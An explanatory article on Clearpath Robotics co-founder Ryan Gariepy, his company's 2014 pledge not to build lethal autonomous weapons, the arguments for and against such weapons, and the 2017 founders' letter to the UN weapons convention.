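# Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath Robotics and the 2017 founders' letter against killer robots

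## Who is Ryan Gariepy, and why did a company with military clients speak out?

Ryan Gariepy is a Canadian engineer and a co-founder of Clearpath Robotics, which makes unmanned vehicles in Kitchener, Ontario. On 13 August 2014 he published an open letter in which the company promised not to build robots that kill without a human decision. Clearpath had military customers at the time and intended to keep them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots believed that no company had made such a declaration before (*Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*, 2014). On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence companies from 26 countries signed a letter urging the United Nations to act against the same weapons. Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced the next day that Gariepy had been the first to sign.

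### From mine clearing to research robots

Gariepy studied mechatronics, a mixture of mechanical, electrical and computer engineering, at the University of Waterloo. He finished his bachelor's degree in 2009 and launched Clearpath the same year with Matt Rendall, Bryan Webb and Patrick Martinson, all from the same programme, according to the University of Waterloo's *Robotics company co-founder cites Waterloo connection* (2026). Rendall became chief executive and Gariepy chief technology officer. Gariepy also took a master's degree while the company was getting started. He said in Robohub's *Coming of age* (2015) that people generally regard this as "a bad idea in terms of stress levels".

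According to Scott, in *Q&A*, Gariepy co-led Clearpath as chief technology officer until 2023, when the American industrial automation company Rockwell Automation bought it. Since July 2025 he has been Rockwell's vice-president of robotics, a job that covers research, strategic planning and public engagement, as he explained in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Rockwell Automation’s Ryan Gariepy to Expand Autonomous Solutions Beyond Material Handling*. He also co-founded and chairs the Canadian Robotics Council.

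*Work Ethic* (Hennessey, 2014) recounts that the company began with an idea that Rendall and his fourth-year design team at Waterloo had for a machine to clear land mines. In a company release that appeared as RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Used for Lifesaving Humanitarian Research* (2014), Rendall added that the founders had pictured a swarm of small mobile robots, which gave Clearpath its name. He also described a motive that bears on the later pledge. In 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, discussion of robots centred on drones and bomb disposal, and the four students wanted to show that the same systems could serve "a much more humanitarian purpose". Clearpath Robotics (2014) put that account on its website three months after the pledge, so Rendall may have tidied it a little in hindsight. Gariepy's version is more commercial. He told Robohub that the founders saw work that machines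 could do in snow shovelling, mining and farming, and noticed that smartphones and electric cars were making sensors and batteries cheap.

Clearpath sold vehicles for other people's research. Its first product was the Husky A200, a four-wheeled unmanned ground vehicle (a land vehicle that someone drives remotely or that drives itself). Buyers add their own sensors, arms and software to its rugged base. The University of Toronto used a Husky as a stand-in for a Mars rover in a project with the Canadian Space Agency, and Rendall told Powell, in *Clearpath’s robotic revolution*, that this sale convinced the founders that someone would pay for what they were doing. Clearpath also gave some robots away through a grant programme for university robotics. Researchers at the University of Coimbra in Portugal received a Husky this way and fitted it with ground-penetrating radar and an arm with a metal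 detector to look for land mines, which had been Clearpath's own first idea. Trouble with the arm cut short their first field tests, in 2013. Clearpath turned a profit 18 months after it brought the Husky to market and sold its thousandth robot in 2014. By 2015 it also made the larger Grizzly, the smaller Jackal and a boat called the Kingfisher, at prices from about $10,000 to $125,000.

Many of Clearpath's first customers were Canadian universities. By August 2014 the company had 56 employees and had worked for Canada's Department of National Defence, the US Department of Defense, the Canadian Space Agency, Google and MIT. A year later, in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, Gariepy told Morley that the American military work was with "the research arms" of the Navy, Army and Air Force. He says in the University of Waterloo's *Made by Waterloo* that Clearpath started out commercially, without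 early venture capital or military funding, which was unusual for a robotics firm. Powell's profile covers prices and financing but gives no figure for the military share of sales. The military seems to have been one of several kinds of customer for a general-purpose machine, and the company would probably have existed without it.

### What counts as a killer robot

"Killer robot" is the popular name for what diplomats call a lethal autonomous weapon system. Gariepy told Morley that he preferred the longer term, "because I'm an engineer", though he credited the shorter one with catching the public's eye. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, by Christof Heyns (2013), then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, provides a common starting point for a definition. Heyns adopted the definition from the US Department of Defense and Human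 Rights Watch. It covers any robotic weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more human involvement. An autonomous machine works in an open and changing setting, so it may act unpredictably, though it does not have free will. Heyns contrasts this with automatic machines such as household appliances, which run in a structured and predictable setting.

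How much a person still decides is a matter of degree, and the usual way to describe it is by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) has the standard wording:

- With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Heyns's example is the armed drone, whose distant operator takes the decision to fire.
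- With a human on the loop, the robot selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The Phalanx gun on American warships, which detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, fits here so long as a sailor is supervising it and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the robot selects and fires without any human input. Israel's Harpy comes close: it is a "fire-and-forget" weapon that looks for radar emitters and destroys them.

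These definitions are hard to apply to real weapons. An operator who can override the machine may have no real chance to do so, because, as Heyns points out, robots often decide in nanoseconds and on data that the supervisor cannot see. He counted such weapons as autonomous in effect, and so did Human Rights Watch. The US Defense Department's directive of November 2012 has a separate name for human-supervised weapons but also includes them in its general term "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) explain (IHRC is Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic). Whether a Phalanx is a lethal autonomous weapon therefore depends on the definition used. The Harpy seems to meet Heyns's definition word for word, yet he wrote in the same report that nobody had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, presumably because the Harpy attacks radars and he had people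 in mind. The sentry robots that Samsung built for the border between the two Koreas had human operators but also an "automatic mode", so a single machine could change category when its mode was switched.

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols its member states add over time. Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, Protocol IV blinding lasers, and Protocol V the explosive remnants of war. A new protocol could regulate autonomous weapons, but the members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling states can hold it up. In the summer of 2014, the convention had 117 states parties. They had just held a first meeting on autonomous weapons, which 87 countries attended, and were to decide in November whether to continue the talks.

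Pressure for a treaty came mainly from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that started in London on 23 April 2013. Nine organisations steered it, according to the Campaign's *Consensus*, and the members included Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that had drafted a call for a ban in 2010. The Campaign wanted a complete ban before anyone fielded the weapons, a position Clearpath would later support. Heyns asked only for national moratoriums on testing, producing, transferring and using them until states had agreed on a framework.

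### The staff debate and the poll

The fullest account of how the company reached its position comes from the robotics researcher AJung Moon, who interviewed Gariepy within a week of the pledge for Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014). Gariepy told her that Clearpath had followed the issue closely since Heyns published his report in April 2013. Right before Christmas that year, the employees spent a Friday afternoon debating lethal autonomous weapons. The company then ran an internal poll to check for a consensus, after which Gariepy drafted the letter. About eight months passed between the debate and the letter.

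Moon writes that the company acted on the wishes of its 56 employees. She doesn't give the poll's question or tally, so it is hard to know whether anybody voted against. The letter's phrase "we, as a whole, feel" allows for the possibility that a few employees disagreed.

Heyns's report in particular would have interested a firm like Clearpath. He observed that the same robotic platform can serve civilians or soldiers, and that its owner can use it to defuse a bomb or fit it with a weapon. That description fits Clearpath's Husky. He also asked developers of robotic systems to draw up codes of conduct on lethal autonomous robots, and Human Rights Watch had asked roboticists for much the same thing five months earlier. Clearpath's promise fell well short of a professional code, but until its letter the Campaign had received no support from the for-profit side of robotics.

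Gariepy's own reading went back further. When Morley asked him in 2015 how he had become interested, he said that the issue was "coming up more and more" and named three works. One was *Losing Humanity*, in which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that fully autonomous weapons could not satisfy the laws of war and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for any crimes that resulted. (He dated it to 2013; Human Rights Watch (2012) released it on 19 November 2012.) Another was *Wired for War*, Peter W. Singer's 2009 book on military robotics. The last was *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a 2009 textbook by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, so Gariepy knew the best technical case for autonomous weapons before he came out against them. Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep their use of force within the law, and he thinks such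 machines might behave better in war than frightened or angry soldiers.

Clearpath could have turned down the work without going public. Over the years, Gariepy gave several broadly consistent reasons for speaking out. He told Moon that the statement was the right thing to do and matched what the staff and the company's partners believed. He told Morley that private industry was quickly taking over robotics research from the military while people still behaved as if governments had the most say in it, so the technology might exist before the international community could act. Some years later, at a talk in Waterloo that Communitech covered, he said he did not want to open a newspaper one day and see Clearpath's black and yellow robots carrying weapons into battle, and that "we can't stop this on our own". A company that refuses an order has little control over what the buyer or a competitor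 does next, so it needs a law to restrict them.

He also saw no contradiction in having military clients. In the same talk he told his audience that Clearpath was a defence contractor, that armed forces serve a valid purpose, and that providing them with robots is a good thing. He objected to one use of the machines. He had told Morley that unmanned systems keep service members out of danger, and that the question was whether a human could always have some part in the decision to use lethal force.

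Sources disagree about how much Clearpath was risking. Gariepy wrote in the letter that the company had more to lose than others might, and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada agreed. Hannon told Moon that Canadian firms depend on research money from abroad, especially from the United States, and that a stand like this could put off partners. A writer for The New Atlantis (2015), who heard Gariepy speak at a UN meeting in Geneva the next spring, doubted that Clearpath had much to lose. He argued that technology now flows mostly from civilian firms to the military and that the pledge brought free publicity, and he noted Gariepy's admission that it had helped him recruit top engineers. Vice was unimpressed because Clearpath was not a major arms company, and argued that little would change until a company like Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman signed up.

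The sceptics have a point, since no one has named an existing contract that Clearpath gave up, and in 2015 Gariepy was still talking about losing some military work as something to expect "at some point". But he also told Morley that the interest from job applicants and the level of public support had surprised him. If that is true, those benefits cannot have been the motive, and the staff who voted after that Friday debate had reason to think they were taking a real, if modest, risk with their employer's future business.

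The letter soon took Gariepy to New York, where he spoke at a side event of the UN General Assembly on 21 October 2014. He sat next to Heyns and addressed delegates from more than two dozen countries. Many of the questions went to him because he knew how the machines worked. In an account by Clearpath Robotics (2014), he said he was surprised to learn afterwards that only a few earlier discussions had included anyone "familiar with the underlying technology".

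## What exactly did Clearpath promise in 2014, and on what grounds?

Clearpath made its promise not to build killer robots in a statement that accompanied Gariepy's open letter on 13 August 2014, not in the letter itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published the full letter and, above it, quoted the statement as saying that Clearpath had "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". In the letter, Gariepy called for an international ban and explained that Clearpath would continue to work for armed forces. The company did not promise to give up weapons or military work altogether.

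### What the company would and would not do

The promise concerns Clearpath's own products, and its scope differs between versions. In August the company said only that it would not manufacture killer robots. Gariepy went further at the UN event in New York in October, where, according to Clearpath Robotics, he said that the company would not develop lethal autonomous weapons "nor pursue any opportunities brought to us by others" that might encourage their development. When Morley interviewed him in 2015, the policy was to refuse any work related to such weapons. Clearpath also included the promise in its announcement of a new round of financing, RoboticsTomorrow's *Clearpath Robotics Raises $14 Million to Accelerate Vision for Ethical Industrial Robotics* (2015), so its investors knew about it.

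The difference between these versions matters for a company that sells software and bare vehicles. A firm that writes the driving software for somebody else's robot tank has not manufactured a weaponized robot, but it has surely done related work. None of the versions has an end date or gives outsiders a way to check on the company. Nor does any of them cover what a customer does with an unarmed robot after buying it, which later became a problem.

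Gariepy aimed his call for a ban at governments. He wrote that developing killer robots was "unwise, unethical, and should be banned on an international scale", and he asked anyone with influence over public policy to stop it. He also asked people who saw a business in the technology to use their skills elsewhere. At one point he insisted on "the strictest regulation", a weaker demand, since strict rules could still permit some of these weapons. But the rest of the letter leaves little doubt that he wanted a ban, as the Campaign did.

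Clearpath would keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, "especially in areas with direct civilian applications", though the wording did not limit it to those areas. Gariepy's examples were logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Reconnaissance is the closest of these to combat, because a robot that finds a target for a human gunner has taken part in the attack. The letter allows this, and it does not rule out selling an armed robot, provided that a person decides when to fire.

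### Where the definition draws the line

Gariepy defined killer robots as lethal autonomous weapons systems, in which "a human does not make the final decision" before the machine takes "a potentially lethal action". How the machine drives, navigates or recognises objects makes no difference. He wrote that the term does not cover every machine developed for military purposes, or every machine that acts without human direction. Clearpath sold both kinds. Heyns's definition, which depends on what the weapon can do by itself, will usually give the same answer, but a sentry gun with a manual and an automatic mode is autonomous under Heyns's definition even when a soldier is firing it, and arguably not under Gariepy's.

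Clearpath could have built a remotely fired robot without breaking its 2014 pledge, because a person pulls the trigger. Vice's report on the pledge mentioned remote-controlled machine guns that rebels in Syria were rigging up, and similar weapons that US Army Rangers were soon to take to war. Gariepy told Scott in 2026 that he supported even weaponized robots "to some degree", which fits the text of the pledge.

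A defensive gun under human supervision, such as the Phalanx, which fires unless a sailor stops it, is harder to classify. On a plain reading, the machine makes the final decision and the sailor can only veto it, so the weapon fails Gariepy's test. But the Phalanx mostly shoots at missiles, and destroying a missile is not normally lethal, whereas destroying a crewed aircraft is. The same gun could therefore pass or fail depending on its target. HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies*, which welcomed the pledge, foresaw this "slippery slope" and gave anti-missile systems as an example, since they have to react before a human could approve anything. Gariepy did not mention them in the letter.

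He faced harder cases in Geneva in April 2015, when the CCW held its second informal meeting on autonomous weapons. Ninety countries took part (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2015). On 14 April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held a lunchtime side event where Gariepy spoke alongside Moon and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology. According to the Campaign's *Listen to the dictates of the public conscience* (2015), the event would look at the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to "principles of humanity" and the public conscience. It would also consider what commitments companies could make and whether opinion polls could show what the public conscience demanded.

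The hypothetical cases came up that evening over beers by the lake, when Mark Gubrud, who was writing about the meeting for The New Atlantis, pressed Gariepy on where he would draw the line. Gubrud called members of the Campaign his colleagues in the article, so he was not asking as an opponent.

Gubrud asked about a client who already has an autonomous tank and wants Clearpath to work only on the navigation, so that the tank doesn't run anybody over. Gariepy refused at once, saying, "You just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon." His refusal goes beyond the August promise about manufacturing and matches the wider promise he had made in New York. It also rules out work that might do nothing except prevent accidents, which is consistent if the aim is to keep such tanks from existing at all.

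Then Gubrud asked about a drone that patrols an estate with a taser. The drone is probably forbidden, because the definition includes the words "potentially lethal" and tasers sometimes kill, although a maker who thought its taser safe enough could argue otherwise. Diplomats had faced the same difficulty. Gubrud (2015) wrote that the chair of the previous year's meeting had assured him that the word "lethal" did not make robots with tasers and pepper spray acceptable.

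In the last case, a missile maker wants to steer its missile away from any human being it detects, using an algorithm on which Gariepy holds the patent. The algorithm makes no decision to kill. If a person has chosen the target and launched the missile, the definition seems to allow it. If the missile picks its own targets, the algorithm is a safety feature on a forbidden weapon. That makes it much like the tank's navigation, so by the reasoning he had just used, Gariepy should have refused this use too.

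He didn't work through either case. He said he didn't want to think about all that and had a business to run, and he told Gubrud, "You guys think about it, and tell me what to do." He explained that one advantage of being an entrepreneur was that he needed no ready-made rule for such cases: "I can change my mind, or decide as the situation arises." He still wanted a law, even though it was the only thing that would take that freedom away.

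His remarks deserve limited weight, because he made them over a drink and was talking about borderline cases rather than the whole pledge, but they show how much of the pledge depended on one executive's judgement. No law on fully autonomous weapons was close, either. In Wareham's account, no state at the meeting said it was actively pursuing them, and only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them. Canada, Clearpath's home country, said it had no plans ever to acquire them, but it would not support a ban.

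### Frightened soldiers and lawful machines

Gariepy wrote that his staff had debated the pros and cons at length. He conceded one point to the other side, that a computer would "possibly" be less likely than a soldier to make rash decisions under fire. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose textbook Gariepy had read, based his whole case on that possibility.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin starts from the observation that people have killed civilians in every age and still do, after 150 years of humanitarian law. Soldiers are afraid, tired and angry, and they want revenge for dead friends. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a soldier and would feel no rage. It could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information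 to fit what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely reason the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that if machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a duty to use them. Israel made a similar argument in Geneva, saying that prudent use of such weapons might promote compliance with the law.

But Arkin sets strict conditions. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a 2015 printed debate in which he argued against a ban, he limits the robots to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. They would fight alongside soldiers, and only in high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet few civilians. He does not want them in counterinsurgencies, yet one of his sources on how badly soldiers behave is a US Army mental health report on troops fighting a counterinsurgency in Iraq.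 His laboratory had only a prototype tested in simulation, and he supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the approach could work.

So the two men's positions were closer than their labels suggest. Neither wanted anyone to deploy these weapons in 2015. Arkin wanted research to continue and its results to guide the rules, while Gariepy wanted to settle the question.

Gariepy gave three reasons in the letter for thinking that the drawbacks far outweighed any benefit. One was that a robot would lack the morality or emotional understanding to intervene against inhumane orders. This is a strong point against Arkin, because the army that gives an unlawful order may well control the software that is supposed to reject it. Arkin himself lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his view. Another reason was that computers would not,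 in the foreseeable future, be able to judge whether a target was legitimate or force proportionate. That was a forecast about technology, and it becomes a weaker ground for a permanent ban as machines improve. A think tank, the Center for a New American Security, warned the delegates in Geneva against deciding what machines could never do on the basis of what they could do then.

His remaining reason was that owning such weapons might lead people to value human life less. Some years later, in his talk in Waterloo, he asked whether the Vietnam War would have ended as soon as it did if machines had been fighting in place of American soldiers. But this concern applies equally to remotely controlled robots, which also keep soldiers from dying, the benefit Gariepy praises in unmanned systems. If wars become longer or more likely when a country can win them with few deaths among its own soldiers,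 his argument is also a reason against some of the work that Clearpath meant to keep.

### Strange failures

Gariepy's most frequent argument came from his work in robotics. In his Geneva talk he described a trade-off between a robot's flexibility and its predictability, and he worried that armies would choose flexibility. He illustrated this with recent findings about neural networks that classify images. Earlier that week the computer scientist Stuart Russell had told the delegates that such networks could outperform people. But the findings showed that the networks also identified familiar objects in uniform patterns, and failed to recognise a picture after someone had added carefully designed noise too slight for a human to notice.

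His description matches *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). They took networks trained to classify photographs or handwritten digits and used an algorithm to alter images step by step, raising a network's confidence in its classification. The resulting images meant nothing to a human viewer, but the networks classified them as particular objects with 99.99% confidence. An earlier experiment had shown the reverse problem, in which an imperceptible change to a picture of a lion could make a network label it a library.

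Gariepy told the audience in Waterloo about a network at OTTO Motors, Clearpath's industrial sister firm, that periodically mistook other OTTO robots for household furniture. "It makes zero sense," he said, according to Communitech. In BBC News' *Call to ban killer robots in wars*, he said more generally that when these systems fail, "they fail in unpredictable ways", and that image recognition lacks the context to be "judge, jury and executioner on a battlefield".

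One reply is that people make terrible mistakes too. Civilians care how often a weapon kills the wrong person, so a machine that rarely makes odd mistakes could be safer than a soldier who often makes understandable ones. This is a good reply if someone can measure the error rate beforehand, and Gariepy's examples are relevant to whether anyone can. Tests in ordinary conditions may miss a failure that nobody thought to look for, but that an enemy has every reason to find. Copies of the same network also share the same fault, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake on the same day.

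After twelve years of progress, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats images doctored to fool a network as an unsolved problem. Making networks resistant to them may not be enough, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a resistant network need not classify things as people do. This supports great caution about weapons that rely on such networks. It is weaker support for banning every autonomous weapon, since a simple system in an empty stretch of sea has far fewer ways to go wrong.

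### Cheap weapons and flash wars

Gariepy had warned in the letter that killer robots could "proliferate rapidly" because they were cheap. Asked how far off such weapons were, he said in Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014), "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet." At the New York event that month, he told delegates that safe versions were a long way off, but that anybody could deploy unsafe ones very cheaply. Some delegates worried about non-state armed groups. In Geneva he went through the low prices of the components, which implied that a manufacturer could mass-produce the weapons.

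The weapons' low cost increases the danger and also makes a ban harder to enforce. Arkin doubted that a ban would work and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Russell was more hopeful, telling the meeting that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allowed for meaningful human control. They might be able to, but the owner could change the software after they left. A treaty would probably restrain governments and large manufacturers more than it would restrain someone with a workshop, but that would still help because mass production needs factories.

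In Waterloo, Gariepy argued against the feeling that the weapons were inevitable. People walked on the moon in the 1960s and 1970s, he said, so "where is my moon cottage?" His point was that humanity can decline to pursue a technology it already has. The comparison is poor, because a moon colony would cost a fortune and he had been telling everyone how little a killer robot costs. He was more convincing when he told the same audience that a device for deciding whether to kill a person is "really only good for killing". Military satellites and nuclear research had produced useful civilian technology, but civilians would lose little from a ban on this device.

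He also described what he called a "flash war", after the flash crashes that trading algorithms sometimes cause on the stock market. In his scenario, two hostile countries put autonomous weapons on either side of a disputed border. Something goes wrong, perhaps in a situation nobody tested, and one side's machines fire. The other side's machines respond, and the fighting escalates before any human can step in. Gariepy said an exchange can cancel bad trades afterwards, but "you can't do that with human lives".

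Arkin treats the same speed as a reason for autonomy, because battle already moves too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions. A country that requires human permission to fire may lose to one that doesn't. He would let humans override the robots, but an override is of little use in a war that escalates faster than people can react. His central comparison, between one robot and one frightened soldier, doesn't address escalation either, since the two sides could still blunder into a war even if every machine on the border followed its rules perfectly. A flash war is a conjecture by analogy, and Gariepy didn't estimate how likely one was. But it is perhaps his best argument for a treaty in particular, because neither country can safely slow its weapons down unless the other does.

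### Distant programmers and lost accountability

Gariepy told BBC News that an autonomous weapon never really decides anything "in a vacuum", because programmers and scientists thousands of miles away have in effect already made the decision, without knowing the situation in which the weapon will be used. This fits a little awkwardly with his point about unpredictable failures, since it is odd to say that engineers decided what a network would do if they could not foresee it. The two claims are consistent only if he means that engineers choose the rules but that nobody decides on any particular death.

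A defender of the weapons would reply that a commander still chooses when and where to send the robot, and does know the situation. Arkin's narrow missions would also give the programmers a much better idea of what the robot would meet. The strength of this reply depends on how long the weapon operates and over how large an area. A commander decides a good deal about whom a robot may kill by releasing it into one building for ten minutes, but very little by releasing it over a province for a month.

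The "chain of responsibility", as Gariepy called it in Waterloo, raises a similar difficulty. A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime, but not a robot. Critics of the weapons disagree about whether anyone else could be held responsible. Asaro told BBC News that the people who made the weapon might be. Human Rights Watch argued in a report just before the Geneva meeting that programmers, manufacturers and commanders would all escape liability under existing law. Arkin thinks the problem is the same as with any other weapon, and that a human being must always bear responsibility for its use, whether a scientist, an industrialist, a commander or a soldier. He adds that robots could record what everyone on the battlefield did, which would help prosecutors.

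Saying that somebody must be responsible does not settle who it is, and everyone on a list as long as Arkin's can blame someone else. Legislators could close much of this gap in responsibility by making the commander liable for whatever the robot did, if commanders had enough control for the punishment to be fair. The objection is therefore stronger against deploying the weapons under present law than against ever having them.

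Most of Gariepy's arguments share this limit, since better engineering or better law could in principle answer them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues for a ban on grounds that neither could answer. He grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still considers such targeting wrong. He bases his objection on the moral foundation of the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, not on casualty counts. If he is right, even a weapon that never misidentified anything would be unacceptable. Gariepy made a similar point in New York in 2014, when he told delegates that the technology becoming possible would not make it the right thing to do.

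## What did the 2017 founders' letter ask for, and what came of it?

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, released the founders' letter in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Formal UN talks on autonomous weapons were due to begin the same day. The members of the CCW had agreed to them unanimously in December 2016, and 19 states already wanted an outright ban, according to the organisers' press release, republished as Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). But the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of state delegates that was to hold the talks, was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions to the UN. Walsh complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*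 that the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

Walsh had helped to organise a similar letter two years earlier, at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed it when it came out, and over 20,000 people had signed by August 2017. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak endorsed it. The researchers, most of whom worked in universities and laboratories, called for a ban. With the new letter, Walsh wanted to show that the people selling AI and robots shared their concerns. Until then, Clearpath was the only company to have formally called for a ban.

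### A letter without the word "ban"

In the six-paragraph *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders said they felt "especially responsible" for raising the alarm because others might turn their companies' technology into weapons. They welcomed the GGE, praised the choice of the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as its chair, and offered their engineers' technical advice. They regretted the cancelled meeting and urged states to double their efforts in November.

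The founders warned that lethal autonomous weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare", with fighting on a larger scale than ever and too fast for humans to follow. They also warned that despots and terrorists might use the weapons against innocent people, and that hackers might take them over. The letter gives no evidence for these claims, which is normal for its length, and most of them resemble what Gariepy had been saying since 2014.

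The founders asked states to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from "misuse" of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects. They ended by imploring states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They did not mention a ban or a treaty, define the weapons or set a deadline. A government could agree to all of this while favouring a voluntary code of conduct. The word "misuse" also suggests that some uses would be acceptable.

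The demand for a ban came from the press release, where it appeared in the headline and the first sentence. Walsh, Stuart Russell and Gariepy each called for a ban there in their own names, Gariepy in almost the same words as in his 2014 letter. Morris (2017) noted that the founders' letter was "more circumspect" than the press release, although his article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Some founders may have been willing to sign only the milder text, so it's unsafe to assume that everyone who signed wanted a ban.

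The signatories also promised nothing about their own products. Clearpath had already given up a line of business, at least on paper, and in its announcement Rendall called it "a very conscious and deliberate choice" for the company to build robots that improve humanity rather than destroy it. The letter did not commit the other founders who signed it to do the same.

### Who signed, and who signed first

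The press release and Clearpath's announcement both name Gariepy as the first to sign. Clearpath's announcement came out a day later and repeats much of the press release's wording, so the two are not independent sources. IEEE Spectrum, which interviewed Gariepy about the letter, also called him the first signatory but gave no evidence of its own. The claim therefore rests on the word of the organisers, who collected the signatures and should know. It is also plausible, because anyone looking for company founders to sign such a letter in 2017 would have thought of Gariepy early.

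The published list is not evidence for or against the claim. Gariepy is tenth, but the list is ordered by country, starting with Australia. Eight Australian entries and the Canadian deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio come before him. No copy of the list gives the dates of the signatures.

The press release put the total at 116 founders from 26 countries. The list then grew, although Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) shows only 110 signatures. The institute was counting entries, and some entries contain several founders of the same company. Two other copies, one on the website of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and one among the papers of the Dutch parliament, show what happened. The table counts each person once.

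| Copy of the letter | Entries | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parliament's copy | 89 | 114 | 26 |
| Campaign's copy | 100 | 125 | 28 |
| Future of Life Institute | 110 | 137 | 28 |

The Dutch copy is the closest to what Walsh released, because it lists the same 26 countries as the press release. It has 115 names, one fewer than the official figure, and includes Shahid Memon of the Indian firm Vanora Robotics twice, once as "Memom". The Campaign's copy also repeats Memon, and it lists Mustafa Suleyman twice, once alone and once with Demis Hassabis, his fellow co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis is missing from the Dutch copy, so he probably signed after the release. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, appears only in the institute's version, which includes an invitation for more companies to write to Walsh.

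These discrepancies look like ordinary clerical slips in a list that kept growing, but they matter for one common error, which is to count signatories as companies. IEEE Spectrum's subheading referred to representatives of "116 companies", but the figure was for people, and the Dutch copy lists five founders from the Swiss firm Nnaisense alone. Fewer than 90 companies were represented.

### Objections in 2017

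Many readers learned of the letter as a story about Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX and head of Tesla. Fortune put him in its headline, and IEEE Spectrum in its subheading. The organisers had encouraged this by listing him first in their selection of signatories, and Clearpath named him first among those "joining Gariepy". Musk's name surely brought the letter more attention than Gariepy's would have, but it also made a collective statement by robotics firms look like one celebrity's opinion and obscured the absence of the large arms manufacturers. Morris pointed out that an arms race was arguably already under way, and named four companies that had autonomous weapons or their precursors for sale or in development. None of the four, Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems, is on any version of the list of signatories.

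IEEE Spectrum's writer mainly objected that a ban would be practically impossible to implement, since civilian and military robots use much the same technology and a weapon with a human in the loop may differ very little from one without. He also saw little tangible progress since the researchers' letter of 2015, and thought the questions critics had raised then were still open. When he asked Walsh how states were supposed to protect everyone, Walsh proposed an international ban like those on chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

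That answer makes up for the letter's vagueness but doesn't remove the practical difficulty. An inspector can recognise a land mine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval.

Gariepy, speaking for himself and not the other signatories, largely conceded this. He had not found any feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and is also easy for a third party to audit. This is a significant admission from an advocate of a ban, and it is less hopeful than what Russell told the delegates in Geneva about inspections.

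He suggested "proper, auditable fail-safes" instead, meaning reliable records of who had authorised a machine to take lethal action. These would let investigators trace the person responsible, though they would not stop a weapon from firing by itself, and they would be just as useful for weapons that a human controls. He did not claim to have worked out the details. He asked whether a soldier who authorises such a system is approving the release of a single weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set length of time.

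He also hoped the UN talks would produce a shared understanding that wars should not be fought in this way, which could put pressure on governments even without a specific ban. This seems the best reply to the feasibility objection, because even without inspections, a rule can change what armies do if breaking it is shameful enough, though shame works best on governments that care about their reputation. IEEE Spectrum's writer, who doubted that a complete ban was right, was "all for" verifiable accountability.

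The Australian academics who commented for the same article were also divided. James Harland of RMIT University saw a rare chance to write the law before the technology arrived, which he said had not happened with land mines. Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney had signed the 2015 letter and still found killer robots terrifying. But she worried that a ban would stop countries like Australia from developing defensive robots while others ignored it. She also worried that people could build weapons at home by attaching a bomb to a shop-bought drone. She concluded that a ban could not be the only strategy. The founders' letter is vague enough to be compatible with her view, which may be an advantage.

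### Nine years of talks

The GGE held its first session in November 2017. The founders' letter already mentions this new date, so they cannot take credit for the session. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding, and under the CCW's consensus rule no treaty followed.

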